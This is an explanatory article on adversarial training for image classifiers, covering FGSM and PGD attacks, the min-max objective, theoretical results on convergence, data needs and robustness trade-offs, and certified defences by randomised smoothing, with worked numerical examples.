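# Adversarial training as a defence, and the gap between white-box robustness and realistic attacks

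## What adversarial training does and what it promises

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. It trains a model on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong even though their true labels have not changed. Throughout training, an algorithm alters the training inputs to fool the current version of the model, which then trains on them with their correct labels. Researchers at Google published the first practical version of the method in 2014, and a group at MIT gave it its present form in 2017. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) still treats that form as the canonical defence of its kind. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that it lowers accuracy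 on unaltered inputs and requires more computation during training.

Most of the evidence for adversarial training comes from one kind of test, in which the attacker can read all of the model's parameters but may change each input only within a small, fixed limit. People who attack real systems usually cannot read the parameters and are not limited to small changes. How much protection a good test result implies against them depends on exactly what the test assumes.

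### One altered image

Researchers had built adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general way of making them for neural networks. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after the researchers added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. Its confidence was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it, according to the figure as reproduced in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*.

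The noise in the most famous adversarial example was so faint that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. An attacker therefore could not have uploaded the example to a website as an ordinary image, and would have needed to feed numbers directly into the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to change every feature by the full ε in the direction its weight makes harmful. With n features and weights of average size m, this shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of features, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 of them. Random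 noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its helpful and harmful parts mostly cancel.

A neural network's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each input feature raises the model's loss (the number that training minimises). The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step in that direction, changing every feature by ε. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network with equal weight on clean digits and on altered digits, which were regenerated against the network as it changed, and the error fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. The benefit therefore came from choosing the worst direction, not simply from training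 on altered digits. However, the 17.9% error rate applies only to FGSM, which is a weak attack.

### What a threat model contains

Calling a model robust means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), whose authors include Goodfellow and Mądry, treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim.

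An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. In malware detection, the attacker wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing from having a harmless program classified as malicious.

The attacker's capability is the perturbation set S, which contains the changes that the threat model allows. Researchers working on images usually define S by a distance and a budget ε, the largest size of change allowed. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The budget is small because small changes do not alter what the picture shows. This reasoning does not apply to malware, where Carlini and colleagues note that an altered program may differ from the original as much as the attacker likes, as long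 as it still does its harm.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker cannot see the weights and has two main options. In a query attack, they send chosen inputs to the target and use the outputs as a guide. Some query attacks need the model's confidence scores, while others need only the predicted label. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, they train a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it, and try them on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. Grey-box attackers fall between these extremes and might know the architecture but not the weights.

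NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and the white-box assumptions very strong. Researchers still test against white-box attackers because they follow a principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on the method staying secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, as a cryptographer may hide a key, but only if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

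### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. No attacker appears anywhere in that objective, so, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, remark, nobody should be surprised that the resulting model does badly against one. Adversarial training puts the attacker in:

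min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ a change to the input, and L the loss. The inner part, "max over δ in S", is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for a given input and a fixed model. E averages that worst-case loss over the data. The outer part, "min over θ", is the training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make this average as small as possible.

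If the worst-case loss for an input is small enough, no change in S can make the model get that input wrong, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it requires finding the true maximum loss. The training objective averages the worst-case loss over inputs, so a model can do well on it while some inputs remain very easy to attack.

Each iteration of adversarial training draws a batch of labelled inputs, searches for the allowed change to each input that maximises the loss under the current parameters, and then updates the parameters on the altered inputs as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that, for a smooth loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input. The theorem's assumptions don't hold for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and the search finds only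 approximate maxima, so the case for this procedure rests on experiments.

### Projected gradient descent

The search in the middle step is usually projected gradient descent, or PGD. FGSM takes one large step. PGD takes several smaller ones and looks again at the gradient each time:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
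3. Move every feature by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ distance this means clipping: any feature that has moved by more than ε goes back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

A two-feature classifier is small enough to work through by hand. Let its score be s = 2x₁ − x₂, with a "positive" answer when s is above zero. The input (0.50, 0.60) is truly positive and scores 0.40, so the classifier gets it right. Set the budget ε = 0.20 and the step size α = 0.12, and use the logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a positive input. The loss rises as the score falls, so each step of the attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂. The budget keeps x₁ between 0.30 and 0.70 and x₂ between 0.40 and 0.80.

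| Stage | Point | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| After step one | (0.38, 0.72) | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| After step two, before projection | (0.26, 0.84) | −0.32 | 0.87 |
| After projection | (0.30, 0.80) | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The first step stays within the budget and nearly changes the classifier's answer. The second exceeds the budget on both features, so clipping moves the point back to the corner of the allowed square, where the score is −0.20 and the classifier is wrong. The attack has lowered the score by 0.60, which is the largest drop possible within the budget (ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.20 × 3).

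The outer minimization then trains the classifier on this corner point with its correct label. One ordinary training update, with a learning rate of 1 and changing only the weights, moves them from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.56). The same corner now scores about +0.20. Because the weights have kept their signs, the corner is still the worst point in the square, so the classifier gets this input right under every allowed change.

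For a linear classifier, a single FGSM step would have reached the same corner, because the gradient always points the same way. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, which is why PGD's extra steps help.

### The experiments of Mądry and colleagues

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put these parts together, and most later work on adversarial training builds on it. Robust optimization had used min-max objectives for decades, but it was unclear whether this one could be solved for a neural network. Solving the inner problem means finding the highest point of a loss surface with many separate peaks, and a method that only climbs uphill may stop on a low one. Earlier researchers had judged the problem too hard and used one-step approximations such as FGSM instead.

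Mądry and colleagues examined the loss surface. For each of five examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes), they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the same region, but the loss values there were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. If all the peaks are about equally high, it hardly matters which one an attack finds.

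From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better adversarial examples than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every such "first-order" attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher need only resist opponents with realistic computing power. The evidence is limited, as they partly concede. PGD keeps finding peaks of the same height when restarted, but this does not rule out an isolated higher peak that it misses, and it does not test attacks that search in some other way.

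Robust training needs a larger model than ordinary training because it has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each data point, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training could make them accurate. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right) from 79.4% to 87.3% under PGD training. Robust accuracy, the share that it still gets right under a stated attack, rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

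The choice of training attack mattered even more. These are the accuracies of the wide CIFAR-10 network under white-box attack at ε = 8/255, after three kinds of training:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

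The network trained on FGSM examples (middle row) gets nothing right against PGD, even though it looks almost invulnerable when tested only with FGSM and scores higher on those attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network learned to recognise them and gained no general resistance. PGD training gives a much lower score against FGSM but a real gain against PGD, the stronger attack. It also lowers clean accuracy by about eight points compared with ordinary training.

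On MNIST, with the large budget of ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. With 100 steps and the best of 20 restarts for each digit, it scored 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer did anything, and that each of the three cut off pixel values below a threshold. Thresholding is a sensible defence against small changes in images that are almost pure black and white. It also suggests that the network had fitted itself closely to the attack it trained on, and its accuracy fell sharply once the budget rose a little above 0.3. When the researchers built the thresholds in by hand, a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test digit.

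In a black-box test, PGD examples made on a separately trained copy of the wide CIFAR-10 network left the target with 64.2% accuracy. The transfer attack used 7 steps, and the white-box attack with the same number of steps left the target with 50.0%. The 45.8% figure is for the 20-step white-box attack. The target was therefore about 14 percentage points more accurate when the attacker lacked its weights, although this attacker still had the defender's architecture, training data and training method.

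All of these figures are averages over test inputs. Jung and Szyller object that a robust accuracy of 90%, for example, gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. To find such inputs, they gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images near the boundary between two classes, and trained a network by the method of Mądry and colleagues. They then took the images for which the network had learned the wrong label and checked whether changing them within the usual budget would make it predict the right one. This worked for 91.1% of them, while a standard attack on ordinary images succeeded 36.8% of the time. Mislabelled images near a boundary should be easy to attack, so the 91.1% is not an estimate for ordinary images, but it does show that a network can be highly vulnerable on some inputs with little effect on its average score.

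### The claim and the common reading of it

Mądry and colleagues made three claims of very different strength. The first, that a model whose worst-case loss is close to zero resists every attack inside S, is true by definition. The second, that PGD can stand in for all gradient-based attackers, is a conjecture. The third is a set of measurements on two datasets, and they called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the test images under a 20-step attack, so it did not meet the condition in the first claim and the guarantee did not apply.

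These results do not mean that the networks were secure. The set S of allowed perturbations was an ℓ∞ ball, and the paper left richer notions of visual similarity to future research. It called robustness to a stated class of attacks a "stepping stone". But the abstract also refers to "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary", and the introduction concludes that secure neural networks are within reach. A hurried reader could easily take "any adversary" to mean any attacker at all, when it means any method of searching within S.

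Two years later, in a plainer statement that Mądry co-wrote, Carlini and colleagues called the threat model of small, norm-bounded changes "highly limited" and said that robustness within it does not imply robustness in more realistic ones. They still defended working on it, because it is precise enough to measure progress by and because a model that fails even there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is right about attackers who can make more kinds of change than the test allows, but it does not obviously cover attackers who know less than the test assumes.

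### Two directions of error

A white-box score overstates safety when real attackers make changes outside the perturbation set S. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of shifting a whole picture by one pixel. Nobody would notice the shift, but it changes pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than a typical ε, so a model trained within S has no guarantee against it. Under Carlini and colleagues' rules, such an attack does not break the defence, because nobody claimed the defence would stop it. The attack may still harm the system's owner.

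The score also overstates safety when the test attack was weak, as it was for the network trained on FGSM examples. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack can only lower it. A particular danger is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients fail to guide an attack to them. Carlini and colleagues hold that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the reverse, which is true only for robustness against the strongest possible white-box attack. If masked gradients defeated the white-box test, an attacker who ignores gradients and queries the model may still succeed.

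A white-box test underrates a defence when real attackers know less than the test assumes. Mądry and colleagues also made PGD examples on a copy of the wide network trained in the ordinary way, which is closer to what an outsider might have. The defended network was 86.0% accurate on these examples, compared with 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under white-box attack. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that white-box attackers on digital images exist at all. Such an attacker would need both the weights and access to the data passing between camera and model, and anyone with that much access could change the model's output directly.

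These errors do not cancel predictably, because one attacker can cause both. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has probably never seen the car's software, so the white-box test is too harsh. But the sticker changes a patch of the image by far more than any small ε allows, so the test is also too lenient. A robust accuracy of 45.8% at ε = 8/255 does not show which error matters more.

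## What has been proved, and what each proof assumes

A better attack could lower the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured, but it cannot overturn a theorem. Theorems hold only under their assumptions, however, and at least one of these almost always fails in practice. The main theorems concern whether adversarial training finds a robust model, how much data it needs, which kinds of robustness conflict, and when a single prediction is certain to withstand attack.

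### Danskin's theorem

Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one training example, which is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S. Each training update needs a direction in which φ falls. Danskin's theorem gives the slope of φ under two assumptions: the perturbation set S is compact (for a set of pixel changes, closed and bounded), and the gradient of the loss with respect to θ varies continuously with both θ and δ. The slope of φ in a direction h is then

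max over δ* of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over every change that attains the maximum loss. If only one change attains it, the formula reduces to the rule behind the usual training update: the gradient of φ equals the gradient of the loss at that worst-case input. The rule holds because a gradient depends only on what happens very close to the current θ, where φ and the loss at that one input agree to first order.

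Mądry and colleagues relied on a stronger corollary, which drops the requirement of a single worst case. They took the gradient at any worst-case input, showed that φ rises when θ moves along it, and concluded that φ falls when θ moves the opposite way. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample. Their co-author Cevher gives a very simple one in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The model has one parameter w and the loss wδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a worst case. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes w negative and the worst-case loss rises. A smaller learning rate does not help, because |w| rises in both directions from zero.

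The loss in this example is already as low as it can be at w = 0, but a gradient step can also raise the worst-case loss even when that loss could still be reduced. Adding a second parameter v gives the loss wδ + 0.1v. With the same choice of δ at w = 0 and a learning rate of t, a gradient step lowers v by 0.1t but moves w to −t. This raises the worst-case loss by 0.99t, although lowering v alone would have reduced it.

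Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. Cevher shows that attacks started from different points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern and found it reassuring, since it hardly matters which of several equal peaks PGD finds. But the choice can matter for the training update, because a step that lowers one peak may raise another. Latorre and colleagues proposed an update direction based on the correct reading of Danskin's theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs), and they write that current theory cannot explain this.

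The kinks that put a network's loss outside the theorem come largely from ReLUs, the most common units in image networks. A ReLU outputs positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks fill no volume, so training will practically never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also gives a general version of the theorem that covers non-smooth losses. Smoothness can still help in practice. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), replacing the ReLU's gradient with a smooth approximation, either for the attack or for the weight update, made the trained network more robust.

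The failure to find a true maximum is harder to repair. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* illustrates it with a network of a single ReLU, trained with squared loss on one point whose input and label are both zero. The loss at an altered input x′ is max(θx′, 0)². With θ = 1 and x′ free to range from −1 to 1, the worst case is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. But the loss is zero for every negative x′, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero there, so training stops while the worst-case loss is still 1.

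Mądry and colleagues answered that Danskin's theorem still applies if S shrinks to a smaller set S′ in which the peak that PGD found is the highest. The update then makes progress against attacks in S′, but the argument does not cover the rest of S. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training with approximate worst cases converges if they meet a stated quality criterion and the loss is smooth. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, calls adversarial training a heuristic, and points to good results against the kind of perturbation used in training.

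### Convergence in very wide networks

Even if every update lowered the loss, training could still get stuck at a poor model. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known result against this possibility. It distinguishes the robust loss, the average loss at the true worst-case inputs, from the surrogate loss, the average loss at the inputs a particular attack finds. For any tolerance τ above zero, it proves that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide ReLU network reaches, with high probability, a surrogate loss at most τ above the lowest robust loss available near the starting weights.

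The proof relies on the fact that a very wide network can be fitted to its data by changing each weight only slightly. Over such small changes, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so for a fixed set of altered inputs the loss is nearly convex (bowl-shaped) and gradient descent can minimise it. But the attack changes the inputs at every step, sometimes abruptly. Gao and colleagues handle this with online learning theory, which allows an opponent to choose a new loss function in each round.

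No practical network is wide enough for the theorem. Ignoring constant factors, each layer needs at least d² units, where d is the number of input features, and at least R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where H is the number of layers and R sets how far the weights may move. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so the first condition alone requires more than nine million units per layer. With ten layers, τ = 0.1 and R = 1, the second requires 10²³. The widest layer in the large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 640 filters.

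The theorem's second limitation, which would remain even in an infinitely wide network, is that it bounds the loss only under the attack used in training. The theorem allows any attack in training, even one that leaves the inputs unchanged, in which case it describes ordinary training. A network trained on FGSM examples can therefore satisfy the bound and still get nothing right under PGD, as happened in experiments by Mądry and colleagues. Gao and colleagues list protection against a wider family of attacks as an open question. They also bound the loss only on the training data, and observe that robustness on new data seems harder to achieve.

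Their paper also bounds the model size needed for robustness, measured by VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Some networks with a VC dimension of at most about n log n can fit any labels on n points. To fit them robustly, giving the right answer throughout a ball around each point, a class needs a VC dimension of at least about n × d, where d is the number of features. For 50,000 training images with 3,072 features, these bounds are roughly 540,000 and 150 million, ignoring constants. The result is consistent with the finding that small networks collapse under PGD training, but it applies to classes that must fit every possible labelling of any well-separated points. Real labels follow patterns, which may make the task much easier.

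Recent theory has turned to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) study Muon, which gives every update to a weight matrix about the same limited strength. They prove a limit on each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch any input vector. If training also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, at rate λ, the norm stays below about 1/λ unless it started higher. From the limits on all layers, they prove that no ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change to the input within given budgets can alter the answer if the correct class leads the runner-up by more than a certain margin.

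The condition is correct but very hard to meet. In Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments λ was 0.0005, which puts the ceiling at 2,000 per layer. For a plain two-layer network and the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the required margin is almost ten million. Actual spectral norms may lie far below the ceiling, and Yan and colleagues describe it as a structural property, not a tight certificate. They also prove a bound on how much the adversarial loss changes in one Muon update, assuming that this loss is smooth in the weights. The adversarial loss is a maximum over δ, and such a maximum can have a kink wherever two worst cases tie, as |w| does at zero, so the assumption can fail even for a network whose parts are all smooth.

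### Why PGD gives only a lower bound

Computing the worst case exactly would reduce all these difficulties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking whether a ReLU network has a given property throughout a region of inputs is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for a fixed pattern the network is linear and easy to check, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be easier to check.

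PGD avoids the problem by using the highest loss it finds, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. Verification methods compute an upper bound instead. When an attack fails and the upper bound is too loose to rule out an adversarial example, nobody knows whether one exists.

Cevher points out that even an exact search for the change that maximises the usual training loss may miss a mistake. The loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose that one allowed change produces probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two wrong ones, and another produces 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first change has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second makes the model answer wrongly. Cevher instead maximises the lead of each wrong class over the correct one and keeps the largest, which would find a mistake whenever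 S contains one, if the search were exact. The original guarantee still holds, because a worst-case loss below ln 2, or 0.69, leaves the correct class with more than half the probability, but a high worst-case loss does not prove that an attack succeeds.

### How much data robustness needs

A model that resists attack on its training images may still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training set fully even under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. They also proved that a gap between ordinary and robust learning can arise whatever the learning method.

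The main model of Schmidt and colleagues has two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the d features are drawn from a normal distribution with mean yθ* and standard deviation σ. The unknown vector θ* has length about √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. Because σ is of order d^(1/4), the noise on any one feature is much larger than its signal. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single labelled example is still enough to learn a linear classifier with an error of at most 1%, because small signals from many features add up. For robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε, about ε²√d examples are enough. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, any method has an expected robust error of almost 50% or worse, which is essentially no better than always giving the same answer.

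For example, suppose there are d = 10,000 features and the noise in each has standard deviation σ = 6. A classifier that uses one labelled example as its weight vector gets more than 99% of new inputs right. But its weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit the noisy weights as well as the useful ones. Shifting every feature by 0.21, about a thirtieth of σ, cancels the signal and cuts accuracy to about 50%. Averaging 100 examples instead removes most of the noise from the weights, and the same attack then has almost no effect.

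The lower bound has to cover every possible learning method, so its proof starts from what can be inferred about θ* from the training examples. With few examples, the best estimate of θ* is close to zero on every feature. The attacker subtracts this estimate from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Attacked inputs from the two classes are then indistinguishable to anyone who knows only the training examples, so no classifier learned from them can separate the classes. The attacker computes one fixed shift for each class from the training data, without using the model, and the same shifts work against every classifier trained on those data. Keeping the weights secret would therefore not help.

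The result depends heavily on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. One example still suffices for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers still need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust. Adding a thresholding layer reduced the data a network needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Photographs do not follow either model, so the factor of √d is evidence that robustness can require much more data, but it is not an estimate of how much more real images require.

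Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that, for a class of perceptible changes, adversarial training may lower robust accuracy on new data when the training set is small, but helps when the set is large enough.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that any class of models with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation set, provided the learner may output a model from outside the class. They also constructed a class of VC dimension 1 for which no method that stays inside the class succeeds. Their method trains many robust models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Adversarial training looks for one network of a fixed architecture, so it stays inside its class and is the kind of learner that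 can fail. The positive result ignores computing time, assumes that the learner can find models that are perfectly robust on its training data, and in general allows the number of examples to grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

### Kinds of robustness that exclude each other

Some conflicts between robustness and accuracy would remain even with unlimited data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced a model of such conflicts in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is again +1 or −1. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is so small that a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y.

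Let d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.95. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A second classifier takes the sign of the sum of the weak features. For a positive input, that sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so this classifier is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04. The strong feature keeps its sign, but the attacker can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.02 to −0.02. The mean of the sum then falls to −200, and the weak-feature classifier is right only 2.3% of the time.

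The classifier that best combines both sources has a clean accuracy of about 99.2%, but it relies mostly on the weak features, and its accuracy falls to about 10% under the same attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. If its clean accuracy is 99.2%, its robust accuracy is at most about 15%.

An attacker with an ℓ1 budget faces a different choice, because the ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes. A budget of 2 allows one large change or many tiny ones. Spreading it over the weak features only lowers their total from 200 to 198, but using it all on the strong feature changes that feature from +1 to −1.

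| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.04 | ℓ1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' total | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict, because with these budgets the accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. An attacker can use the ℓ∞ budget to flip the weak features of a positive input, so that the strong feature points to "positive" and the weak ones to "negative". Using the ℓ1 budget to flip the strong feature of a negative input produces the same mixture with exactly the same probabilities. A classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so any accuracy it gains on one is lost on the other. The same argument applies with the labels exchanged.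 An attacker who can choose either kind of change for each input therefore limits every classifier to at most 50% accuracy.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between ℓ∞ changes and small shifts or rotations of a picture. In their model, the features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, as with shifts of up to three pixels each way. A separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks. For linear classifiers, they also compared an attacker who picks one kind of change with one who blends two. Blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes gives the attacker no advantage, but in this model blending ℓ∞ changes with shifts and rotations makes a stronger attack than either alone.

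The conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness depends on the budgets. If the ℓ1 budget were below 1, the attacker could not change the sign of the strong feature, and the classifier that uses it would keep its 95% accuracy under both attacks. The model also separates strong and weak features more cleanly than natural data does. Tramèr and Boneh warn that a result on such simple distributions does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice, though they did find milder trade-offs in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

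Adversarial training can also fail to converge when data has both strong and weak features. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analysed a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features. They proved that if the classifier and attacker take turns making their best response to the other's last move, the process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. With the numbers above, a cycle can arise when the attacker moves the weak features' means from 0.02 to −0.02 for positive inputs, so the classifier gives those features negative weights. The attacker then moves the means up to 0.06, the classifier makes the weights positive again, and the cycle repeats. Practical training takes one small step per attack instead of a full best response,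 which may reduce the oscillation.

### Certificates from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is the certified defence that scales best to large networks. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

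Suppose that f gives the top answer on noisy copies with probability at least p_A and every other answer with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance) of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If nothing more is known about the other answers, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1 and p_A = 0.95, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645, or 0.82.

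The proof compares noisy copies of the original input with noisy copies of an altered one. If the change is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the top answer's probability can fall only by a limited amount. The worst case is an f whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the change. Even then, a change of length r leaves the top answer with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

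This theorem does not assume a smooth loss, a very wide network or a successful search for the worst case. Its practical weakness is that nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling, and each certificate has a small chance of error. If all of 100,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but reduces accuracy, because f must recognise much noisier pictures.

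Even a flawless certificate covers only changes within its certified radius. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, so the radius of 0.82 does not cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If every value changes by the same amount, the guarantee holds only up to about 3.8/255. Turning a black patch of five by five pixels white changes less than 3% of the picture but moves the image by 8.7, more than ten times the certified radius.

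The other theorems share this limit because each takes S as given. Danskin's theorem concerns the maximum over S, Gao and colleagues let an attack choose inputs from S, and Schmidt and colleagues count the examples needed for an ℓ∞ ball of a stated size. Montasser and colleagues allow any perturbation set, but the learner must still know which one. None of these proofs establishes whether a given S contains what a real attacker would do.

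## White-box experiments: attacks on published defences and benchmark scores

Most trained networks have no useful proof of robustness, so researchers estimate it by attacking them, usually with full access to the model. With the weights, they can compute a gradient in one backward pass, while an attacker limited to queries has to estimate it from many outputs. Black-box scores also depend on the quality of the substitute model or the number of queries, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. By 2018, white-box attacks with many gradient steps were the standard test for a new defence.

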